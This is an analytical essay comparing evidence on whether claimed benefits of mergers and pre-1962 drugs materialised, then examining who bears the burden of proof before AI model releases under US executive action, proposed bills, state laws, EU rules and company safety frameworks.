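A retrospective study compares what happened after a decision with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose a hospital's cost per patient rises from $10,000 to $10,600 in the three years after a larger system buys it, while costs at similar independent hospitals rise from $10,000 to $11,000. The estimated saving from the purchase is about $400 a patient, even though the hospital's costs rose. Economists call this comparison "difference-in-differences". It works only if average costs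 in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the purchase. Buyers don't choose hospitals at random, so if a system buys hospitals whose costs were about to fall anyway, the purchases will seem to have caused the fall.

What a study measures matters just as much. A fall in a firm's costs benefits its customers only if the firm lowers its prices or improves its product. Many older studies measured productivity by revenue, which can make a harm look like a benefit. Suppose a factory's ten workers make 1,000 chairs a year that sell for $100 each, so revenue is $10,000 per worker. After a merger removes a competitor, the factory sells 950 chairs at $110, and revenue rises to $10,450 per worker. Productivity appears to rise by 4.5 percent, although the same workers are making fewer chairs.

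Outsiders can rarely check every benefit that merging firms claimed, because firms submit their estimates in confidence. In 2004 the consulting firm McKinsey came closer than most by comparing acquirers' forecasts with results. *Reviving Merger Control* (Kwoka 2018) cites McKinsey's finding that 70 percent of the mergers it surveyed had not achieved the expected extra revenue. McKinsey found that forecasts of cost savings were more reliable, though about a quarter of companies had overestimated the savings by at least 25 percent.

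These are promises to shareholders, and some would hurt customers if they came true. Rose and Sallet point out in *The Dichotomous Treatment of Efficiencies in Horizontal Mergers* that extra revenue can come simply from higher prices after a rival disappears.

American authorities, like the European Commission, leave most mergers alone. From 2007 to 2018, they fully investigated an average of only 8.5 percent of the mergers they hadn't cleared early. According to Rose and Sallet, when deciding which mergers look suspicious, the authorities also act as if every merger brought at least modest savings. Rose and Sallet call this assumption a "standard efficiency credit". Because the authorities in effect presume a benefit, it matters whether the average merger brings one.

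### American factories

Blonigen and Pierce (2016), in *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency*, studied acquisitions across all American manufacturing. They used confidential census records from 1997, 2002 and 2007 to estimate each factory's productivity separately from its markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit.

Because buyers choose their targets, Blonigen and Pierce compared the acquired factories with similar factories that kept their owners, factories bought a few years later, and factories in deals that companies announced and then abandoned. The last group is a useful comparison because buyers had wanted those factories too, but it would mislead if they had walked away after discovering that the factories were in decline.

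Markups rose in nearly all of these comparisons, by 15 to more than 50 percent of the average markup. Productivity did not rise significantly in any of them, and it fell relative to the factories that most resembled the acquired ones.

Blonigen and Pierce also found no evidence that mergers produced gains elsewhere in the company, whether by closing the worst factories or by combining departments such as accounting. Acquired factories were somewhat more likely to close, but the firms don't seem to have chosen the unproductive ones, and employment outside the factories did not shrink.

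The effect on productivity depended on the type of merger. Productivity improved when the buyer came from a different industry, but the net effect was about zero when both firms were in the same broad industry and negative when they were in the same narrow industry. Mergers between competitors, which are the ones that worry competition authorities, therefore had the worst effect on productivity.

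The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The average estimated markup implies that factories charge about five and a half times what an extra unit costs to make, which is hard to accept for ordinary manufacturing. Blonigen and Pierce could match only about half of the manufacturing mergers to census records. A productivity gain of 1 or 2 percent might be too small to detect in these data.

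Studies of single industries have had mixed results. Rose and Sallet describe a study of 73 mergers between electric utilities, in which the acquired companies became less efficient and the buyers gained little or nothing. In another study, on ready-mix concrete, plants that competitors bought after 1982 became more productive, but the gain was too small to offset the loss of competition, and prices rose.

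### The MillerCoors beer venture

In June 2008 the U.S. Department of Justice let Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest brewers in the United States, combine their American operations. The companies had made an unusually concrete promise that brewing Coors beer in Miller's plants would save a lot of trucking, because many cities were much closer to a Miller brewery than to a Coors one. The department checked this claim, accepted it, and concluded that the savings would probably outweigh any harm to competition.

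Economists could test the claim because the saving varied by location, from nothing in a city next to a Coors brewery to a great deal in a distant one. In *Efficiencies Brewed* (2015), Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg compared beer prices across regions and found that the average increase in market concentration raised prices by about 2 percent, while the average saving in distribution lowered them by nearly the same amount. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders have confirmed a specific saving that merging firms had claimed and found evidence that some of it reached customers.

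But a comparison between regions can't detect a price change that happens in all of them at once. Miller and Weinberg (2016), in *The Market Power Effects of a Merger*, used the same kind of data and found the same regional pattern, but also compared American beers with the imports Corona and Heineken. Inflation-adjusted prices had been falling slowly for seven years. In the fall of 2008, prices of Miller, Coors and Budweiser beers jumped by roughly 6 percent relative to the imports and stayed up until at least 2011. The regional effects nearly canceled out, leaving an increase of about 4 percent that was common to every region.

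Anheuser-Busch, which makes Bud Light, had no part in the venture and got none of the savings, yet it raised its prices by almost as much as the merged firm did. Miller and Weinberg concluded that the two big brewers left in the market were competing less hard than before. In their model, the cost savings offset most of the merged firm's own incentive to raise prices, but the weaker competition left prices 6 to 8 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) later modeled Anheuser-Busch as a price leader and also found that a merger can hurt drinkers in this way even when its savings would have prevented a price increase under ordinary competition.

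Other explanations are possible. A recession was under way, and InBev bought Anheuser-Busch at about the same time. Miller and Weinberg calculated that Anheuser-Busch's costs would have had to rise by 13 percent to explain its prices without coordination, and found no sign of such a rise in the company's public documents. They admit they can't rule out every alternative.

The Department of Justice was thus right about the savings on shipping but wrong about the price of beer. In *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, a summary of their work, Miller and Weinberg estimate that the firms gained slightly more than consumers lost. The venture would therefore pass Williamson's total-welfare test but fail any test that requires customers to be no worse off.

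### Collections of merger studies

In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, the economist John Kwoka collected the results of many retrospective studies of mergers. As Rose and Sallet summarize the book, 66 of the 101 product prices in those studies rose, by an average of 9.5 percent, while 35 fell, by an average of 3.3 percent. The average change across all 101 was an increase of about 5 percent. In his 2018 paper, Kwoka adds that the retrospective studies that looked at costs found average savings of less than 1 percent.

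Two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, whose decisions the book criticizes, attacked its methods in a long critique, *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (Vita and Osinski). Vita followed it with a rejoinder, *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018). They objected that some of the mergers dated from the 1970s and that Kwoka gave no margin of error for his averages. He also gave rough estimates as much weight as precise ones. Suppose one study finds that prices rose by 2 percent, give or take 1, and another finds 20 percent, give or take 15. The simple average is 11 percent, but weighting by precision, as Vita recommends, gives about 2.1 percent.

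Kwoka replied that this kind of weighting isn't feasible for merger studies, and that the older cases belong in the sample. Vita responded by listing economics papers that use such weighting. Vita's criticism most weakens the book's conclusions about remedies, the conditions that authorities attach to a merger, because those rested on six cases in which firms had to sell assets and four in which they had to change their conduct. Kwoka later conceded that three of the cases he had used didn't test a remedy. Rose and Sallet think most of the criticism has little bearing on their question of whether savings are usually large enough to prevent price increases.

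Selection biases the evidence on mergers in both directions. Authorities had already blocked or deterred some of the worst mergers, so the remaining ones look better than mergers in general. But the published ones look worse because economists tend to study mergers that looked dangerous.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) avoided the second problem by studying a comprehensive set of American mergers in retail goods instead of choosing the interesting ones. Prices rose by 1.5 percent on average, far less than in Kwoka's collection, and the quantity sold fell by 2.3 percent. But prices fell by at least 2.3 percent in about a quarter of the mergers and rose by at least 5.3 percent in another quarter.

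This is probably the best evidence on what happens to customers after a typical merger of this kind, and it shows that a substantial minority of customers pay less. It also weakens a common defense of higher prices, that the merged firm is charging more for a better product, because people don't normally buy less of a product when it improves. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that the authorities challenge only mergers they expect to raise average prices by more than 8 or 9 percent, which leaves many mergers with smaller price increases unchallenged.

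### Hospitals

American hospitals that want to merge usually promise lower costs and better care. The American Hospital Association published a report supporting this claim, *Hospital Merger Benefits* (Noether and May, 2017), based on interviews with hospital leaders and a statistical analysis. It found that mergers reduced annual operating expenses by 2.5 percent. A later report for the association found that mergers reduced these expenses by 2.3 percent and that acquired hospitals' revenue per admission fell by 3.5 percent (LaPointe, *Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions Reduce Costs, AHA Report Shows*).

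An independent study by Schmitt (2017), *Do hospital mergers reduce costs?*, found larger savings. He compared hospitals that changed hands between 2000 and 2010 with hospitals that kept the same owner, and estimated that the acquired hospitals' costs fell by 4 to 7 percent in the following years. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, hospitals consistently saved money when they joined a system from outside their local market, but rarely when the buyer already operated nearby. Schmitt told HealthLeaders that the average merger reduces costs, but that results vary widely.

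In *Mergers and Marginal Costs*, Craig, Grennan and Swanson used detailed purchase records from 2009 to 2015 to examine a narrower claim, that a bigger hospital system can bargain for cheaper supplies. Before merging, hospitals paid noticeably different prices for the same supplies, so there was room to save. Yet acquired hospitals saved only 1.9 percent on supplies, and the systems that bought them saved nothing significant. Supplies made up 23 percent of operating costs in these data, so the acquired hospitals' savings were about 0.4 percent of operating costs.

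Both estimates could be right, since a hospital can also save on administration, staff or borrowing. The studies are harder to reconcile on which mergers save money. Craig and colleagues found that savings on supplies, when there were any, tended to come from mergers between nearby hospitals, whereas Schmitt found that overall savings came from mergers with distant buyers. An official trying to predict which hospital mergers would save money could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which study they used.

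Lewis and Pflum (2016), in *Hospital Systems and Bargaining Power*, also studied purchases by out-of-market systems from 2000 to 2010, the kind of deal that produced Schmitt's savings. They found that the prices patients and insurers pay rose by about 17 percent more at the acquired hospitals than at independent ones. If a treatment costs a hospital $10,000 and the insurer pays $10,500, a 5 percent fall in the cost saves the hospital $500, while a 17 percent rise in the price means the insurer pays $1,785 more.

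This seems to contradict the hospital association's finding that revenue per admission fell, perhaps partly because the two findings rest on different measures. Revenue per admission includes payments for Medicare patients, whose rates the government sets, and it also falls if a hospital starts admitting people with simpler problems. The prices hospitals negotiate with insurers are a better test of whether a merger gave them more bargaining power. Prices also rose after some of the state-supervised mergers, which fits this result.

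The leading study of quality, published by Beaulieu and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine in January 2020, compared 246 acquired hospitals with nearly 2,000 others. Mukherjee (2020), in *Hospitals Say Mergers Help Patients and Save Money*, reported that the study contradicted the industry's claims. Patients' ratings of their experience got somewhat worse after an acquisition, roughly equivalent to a hospital falling from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Rates of death and readmission within 30 days did not change significantly.

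Acquired hospitals improved on one group of measures, which track whether staff follow recommended procedures. Beaulieu and colleagues did not credit the new owners, because these hospitals had started to improve faster than the others before the acquisitions. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted the improvement as a benefit of merging.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

The largest retroactive test of claimed benefits concerned medicines. From 1938 until the 1962 amendments, an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe. The amendments required it to show that the drug was effective too. Congress also applied this requirement to drugs the FDA had already let onto the market, and gave their makers two years to prepare.

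The FDA could not review thousands of drugs by itself, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The Academy set up 30 panels of experts for the Drug Efficacy Study. Companies submitted their evidence, and the panels rated about 16,000 claims for more than 3,000 products on a scale from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". The FDA then used the ratings to decide which products could stay on sale.

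| Status in 1984 | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Still undecided | 167 | 5% |
| Total | 3,443 | |

The great strength of these figures is that the government set out to review every drug that had come through the old system, including the ones nobody suspected.

Some of the 1,051 products that failed may have worked. The companies had the burden of proof, so a drug whose maker had never run a proper trial failed just like a drug that had done badly in one. Some products on the successful list had proved only some of their claims and stayed on sale for those. The count also treats a minor cough remedy and a best-selling antibiotic as one product each, so the 31 percent doesn't show how much patients spent on drugs that failed.

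Doctors' confidence in a drug was a poor guide to whether it worked. The best-known example is Upjohn's Panalba, a popular pill that combined two antibiotics. The experts saw no evidence that the combination worked better than one of its ingredients alone, and the other ingredient added risks. Upjohn went to court to keep selling it, but in *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970) a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not by themselves substantial evidence that a drug works. Panalba came off the market that year.

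Most removals took much longer. The panels had finished most of their work by 1969, but the FDA still had to publish its conclusions, consider any new evidence and deal with companies that demanded hearings. The American Public Health Association sued over the delay, and in 1972 a federal judge set deadlines. The judge's order also let some drugs stay on sale while companies ran further studies, if doctors had a strong medical need for those drugs. The FDA missed the deadlines and had to agree to a new schedule in 1980. By 1984, 22 years after Congress had changed the law, 167 products were still waiting for a decision, and a few cases stayed open for decades more.

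As under REACH, delay favored the companies that already had permission. They could keep selling an old drug without evidence until the FDA finished the case, while a new drug needed evidence before it could be sold.

### Which claims held up best

| Claim | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers make factories more productive | No significant gain on average, but some gain when the firms were in different industries | Fairly strong: very broad data, but productivity is hard to measure |
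| MillerCoors would save on distribution | It did, by enough to lower prices by nearly 2 percent on average | Strong: the saving varied by region, and prices followed it |
| MillerCoors would not raise beer prices | Prices rose by about 6 percent relative to imports | Strong on the increase, moderate on its cause |
| Mergers in retail goods benefit shoppers | Prices rose by 1.5 percent on average but fell after a substantial minority of mergers | Strong: a comprehensive set of mergers |
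| Hospital mergers cut costs | Savings of 4 to 7 percent overall at acquired hospitals, and 1.9 percent on supplies | Fairly strong, but results vary widely |
| Hospital mergers lower prices | Prices rose by about 17 percent more after purchases by distant systems | Moderate: one type of merger |
| Hospital mergers improve care | Slightly worse patient experience, with no clear change in deaths or readmissions | Moderate: many hospitals, but buyers chose them |
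| Drugs sold before 1962 work | 65 percent effective, 31 percent not shown to be | Strong on coverage, weaker on whether the failures were useless |

Claims about a specific physical change held up best. Anyone could check on a map how far Coors beer would travel before and after the merger, and the firms had a strong incentive to achieve the saving because they would keep it. Claims that a pill relieves a particular condition also held up fairly well, and a trial could test them before anyone relied on them.

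The least reliable claims were about what firms would later do for other people. A merged brewer or hospital system faces less competition, so it has less reason to pass its savings on to customers. Proof that the savings are real is therefore weak evidence that customers will receive any of them, which is a reason for regulators to make firms prove both claims separately.

Kwoka proposes changing the American rules so that merging firms have the full burden of proving any benefit. Authorities would ignore claims of modest savings, since their thresholds already allow for these, and firms would have to support larger claims with past experience or with documents from well before the merger. These rules would have let Miller and Coors present their trucking estimates but would not have protected beer drinkers, because the department's mistake was in predicting how Anheuser-Busch would respond.

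These findings can't be combined into one number, such as "40 percent of promised benefits arrive", because the studies measured different things. The drug review counted products that met a legal standard, while most of the merger studies estimated an average change in prices or costs. An average saving of 5 percent could mean that every hospital saved 5 percent, or that half of them saved 10 percent and the others saved nothing.

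The definition of success is also unclear. If a hospital system promises to cut costs by 10 percent but cuts them by only 4, a study like Schmitt's would record a real saving even though the system missed its target. Because most promises are confidential, researchers usually can't tell how far results fell short of them. They can test whether a merger did any good, but that is a lower standard than the firms' own promises.

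## Who must prove what before an AI release today

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to prove any benefit before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Most of the rules concern danger, and many require developers only to publish their plans and test results. Lawmakers have written benefit tests for narrower uses of AI, such as driverless cars without mirrors and face recognition by police. These tests work much like the exemptions in competition law.

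### The White House's voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the government runs classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

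Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

On paper, the default rule allows release without requiring proof from anyone. The order deals with benefits separately, by telling federal officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help organizations that would otherwise gain little. But it leaves spreading the benefits to the government, and the developer doesn't have to show that they will occur.

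Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, which ended public access to them. Export controls usually restrict what companies send abroad, but they can also cover foreign nationals inside the United States, so a company that doesn't know its users' nationalities may have to block everyone.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone later that month. At the government's request, it began on June 26 with a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. By July 8, the administration had cleared a broad launch.

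The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps together amount to a license, although no single one of them does. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its product will probably treat a request as mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), had already noted that the order, though voluntary in form, created an extensive system for reviewing models before release.

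The OpenAI case shows that the default had changed in practice. If release were allowed unless someone proved a danger, OpenAI could have launched on June 26 and left the government to make its case, but it waited for approval. Still, one use of export controls and one launch delayed by 12 days are little evidence of a system. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable to the public.

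### What a secret standard does to a burden of proof

The White House finalized its review framework in early August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it.

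Members of Congress have asked for the missing rules. The Office of Rep. Liccardo reports that in June a bipartisan group wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the export control decision. In August five senators asked which laws the administration was relying on and which officials decide whether a company may release a model, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

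A burden of proof is hard to meet if nobody knows the standard. Suppose a developer can run a $2 million test that would make officials 90 percent sure that its safeguards work, or a $20 million test that would make them 99 percent sure. If the standard is 85 percent, a developer that runs the expensive test wastes $18 million and perhaps several months. If the standard is 95 percent, one that runs the cheap test is refused permission. A developer that doesn't know the standard has to guess or ask an official privately.

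Secrecy also weakens the screening effect Tetenov described, because companies with bad products need to know how likely they are to pass before they can tell that applying would lose them money.

The most serious problem is unequal treatment. Officials could hold a company they like to an 80 percent standard and one they dislike to 99 percent, and neither company could prove the difference. The Center for American Progress imagines the government choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding its Democratic counterpart. That example is hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

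The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to score well on published tests and attackers might learn from them. It could still publish who has the burden of proof, how sure officials must be, whether benefits count, and how a company can appeal.

The latest agreement between the White House and AI companies doesn't fill this gap. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a December 31 deadline for the companies to hire outside safety auditors and January deadlines for control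 standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The auditors could produce useful evidence about safety, but the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A developer therefore doesn't automatically lose anything if its auditors are unconvinced, so it has at most a burden of production.

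### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this arrangement with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading bills. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would change the default rule most clearly. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so without proof the model would stay unreleased. Private organizations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would, in effect, formalize what the Trump administration already does. Even so, companies could challenge a refusal more easily if it rested on a statute.

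The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

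Most of the SAFE draft, including its new standards for developers, would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Before the standards apply, the law would mainly help a government that had already found a danger.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is still before a House committee. It contains an explicit comparison of benefits and risks.

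### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

The comparison first appeared in June in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft defined mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it was good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh that risk, considering the probability and size of both. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, kept the basic test.

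Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of bringing benefits worth $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected benefit is $40 billion and the expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer's safeguards are acceptable under the definition. Now suppose another safeguard would cost $1 billion and cut the expected harm to $2 billion. It would clearly be worth having, but the definition wouldn't require it, because the expected benefit already exceeds the expected harm.

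The definition in the FRONTIER Act covers the whole model. A general-purpose model may help millions of people write letters and computer programs, and a developer could count all of those benefits in favor of a release with weak protection against hacking. European competition law avoids this problem with its indispensability condition, which requires firms to justify each restriction separately. In *MasterCard*, the European Court of Justice counted only the benefits of the disputed fee.

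The definition is also a total-welfare test, so the $40 billion counts the same whether it goes to hospitals or to the developer's shareholders. "Anticipated" benefits are forecasts, and in the merger studies, forecasts of what firms would later do for other people proved unreliable.

According to Policy Gradients, the July bill would have private auditors, licensed by the government, judge whether the safety practices of very large developers were adequate. Developers in the next tier down would only need certification that they followed the framework they had chosen. A developer would therefore have to convince an auditor before a dispute reached the government. The quality of the benefit test would depend on how willing auditors were to reject a client's optimistic forecast.

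### Blocking a model in an emergency

In emergencies, the July bill puts the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer then demanded a justification, the Secretary would have to prove at a hearing that the order was warranted, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A court could review the result.

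Anthropic's own draft legislation, which it has circulated in Congress, became public in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

Both texts put the burden of proof on the government, but they differ on whether the model can be on the market while the case is pending. If the case takes three weeks, the model is off the market for those weeks under the July bill and on the market under Anthropic's draft. Leaving it on the market may be tolerable if it runs on the developer's own servers, but if the developer has published the weights, a ruling after three weeks comes too late to recall them.

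"Imminent" is also a hard standard to meet. A model that gradually makes break-ins cheaper for thousands of criminals could do enormous harm without a catastrophe ever being imminent. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the government would probably lose such a case. One advantage of the company's approach, however, is that an official who has to persuade a judge first can't easily use the power to punish a company for its politics.

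Another Senate draft, under negotiation in September, would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under an ordinary duty of care, an injured person has to prove after the event that the company was careless. Benefits can count, because courts often ask whether a precaution's drawbacks would have outweighed its advantages, but nobody has to prove them before release.

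### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements into transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three states requires prior approval.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can seek penalties if a developer breaks these rules or doesn't follow its own framework. But the state has to prove the violation, and a developer that honestly describes weak safeguards may not have committed one.

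The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The word "unreasonable" would have let a developer argue that the benefits justified the risk. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's and removed the prohibition, and with it developers' best opportunity to present evidence of benefit.

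State laws also define catastrophe narrowly. In California, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws the harm must come from a single incident, a condition the June federal draft left out. If criminals used a model to break into 1,000 small clinics in separate attacks and caused $2 million of damage at each, the $2 billion total would meet California's threshold only if a court treated the attacks as one incident.

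### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US state and international rules are converging on published safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to reduce risks as well as describe them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, and can try to rebut the presumption with well-supported arguments that its model doesn't pose such risks. Competition law uses the same kind of presumption for price fixing. The presumption is easy to apply, but training computation is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model trained on data about software flaws could be more dangerous than a large one that writes poetry.

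The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need a license. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, but it would have to prove the violation.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. A signatory divides each major risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

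For example, a developer might score hacking ability from 0 to 100 and treat 80 as the start of an unacceptable tier. If a model scores 70 but the tests could be wrong by 15 points, the developer should treat it as too dangerous without further safeguards. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office a written justification for going ahead. This puts a burden of production on the developer, and to some extent a burden of proof, although the developer sets the tiers itself.

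The Code's test considers only risk. Signatories don't have to show a benefit, and a large benefit isn't supposed to justify releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. In this respect, the Code is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's definition. But a company can still take benefits into account, without saying so, when it decides how much risk is acceptable.

### European exceptions for police and emergencies

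The AI Act has a much more explicit exception for police. It prohibits them from using live face recognition or similar methods to identify people in public places, except for three purposes: finding certain victims or missing people, preventing a specific and serious threat such as a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exception.

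Each use must be strictly necessary. The police must consider how much harm would follow if they didn't use the system, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone involved, including people who just walk past the camera. A judge or independent authority must then be satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate.

Police who want to scan faces at a railway station for six hours to find a kidnapped child would have to explain why they expect the child to pass through that station and why officers with photographs wouldn't be enough. These two requirements are close to the conditions of real gain and indispensability in Article 101. The fair-share condition has no exact counterpart, because the thousands of passengers scanned don't have to gain anything, but the authority must at least consider how the scanning would harm them.

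In an urgent case, the police can begin without authorization and request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results. This works because most of the harm comes from how the police later use the information, so deleting it prevents much of that harm.

The Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems, such as some used to run critical infrastructure or rank emergency calls. Companies normally have to complete a formal assessment before selling these systems. A national authority can allow a particular system to be used sooner for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life and health. During a flood, for instance, an emergency service might need a call-ranking system whose assessment will take another two months.

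However, the benefit justifies only a delay in completing the paperwork. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive safety requirements, and the permission lasts only while the assessment continues. The exception has little practical effect for now, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

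### Driverless cars without mirrors

American vehicle regulators have applied an exemption test to AI for longer than any others. Federal safety standards require equipment that human drivers need, such as mirrors and windshields. A manufacturer that wants to leave out such equipment can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption.

The manufacturer must show that the exemption is in the public interest and meet one of several further conditions. For example, it can show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, or that the exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety. An exemption on either of these grounds lasts up to two years, can be renewed, and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. The public can comment before the agency decides.

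In February 2020, Nuro won the first exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small electric delivery robot. It carried no people and had a top speed of 25 miles an hour, so it had no obvious need for a windshield to protect occupants. NHTSA allowed Nuro to deploy up to 5,000 of the robots over two years, but required it to report on how they operated and consult the communities where it used them. These conditions gave some protection to pedestrians who weren't Nuro's customers.

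Nuro built only a small fraction of that number and later turned to licensing its driving technology to other companies, so most of the forecast benefits never arrived. But if the robots had proved dangerous, the limits on time and numbers would have contained the harm, much as staged access does for an AI model.

Other applicants have waited longer. General Motors asked in 2022 for permission to use its Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel, and withdrew the request in 2024 before receiving an answer. In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox, which Amazon owns, demonstrate its taxis, which also lack steering wheels, on public roads under a separate program for research and demonstrations. Zoox also sought the ordinary exemption so that it could charge passengers.

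The weakness of this system is that the burden of proof depends on a vehicle's equipment. Waymo's taxis keep their steering wheels and mirrors, so the company could put thousands of driverless cars on the road without proving a public benefit to NHTSA. A full-size car driving itself at highway speed needed no exemption, while a robot that carries groceries at 25 miles an hour needed one because it had no mirrors. The standards date from a time when the equipment varied and the driver was always human.

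### Waivers inside the government

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, which mainly means systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that includes the expected benefit. It must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. Agencies can grant themselves waivers from these requirements.

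An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements for a particular system, but only after determining in writing that meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Suppose a veterans' hospital has software that warns doctors of dangerous infections, and full testing would take another three months. The officer might conclude that patients would be in more danger without the warnings than with a partly tested system.

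This is a sensible question, because refusing a waiver isn't always safe. But the person who wants the waiver and the person who grants it work for the same agency, so neither has to convince an outsider. The agency must report its waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, which lets critics object later.

### The companies' own rules

AI developers decide most releases under their own policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with a highly dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, when a model reaches a critical level of capability. Both tests mainly concern whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and neither requires proof that people outside the company will benefit.

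In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had also introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The team that wants to go ahead has to make the safety case, so if the evidence is missing, the model should not move to the next stage. That puts the burden on the right people, but the company judges whether they have met it, and it stands to earn money from the release.

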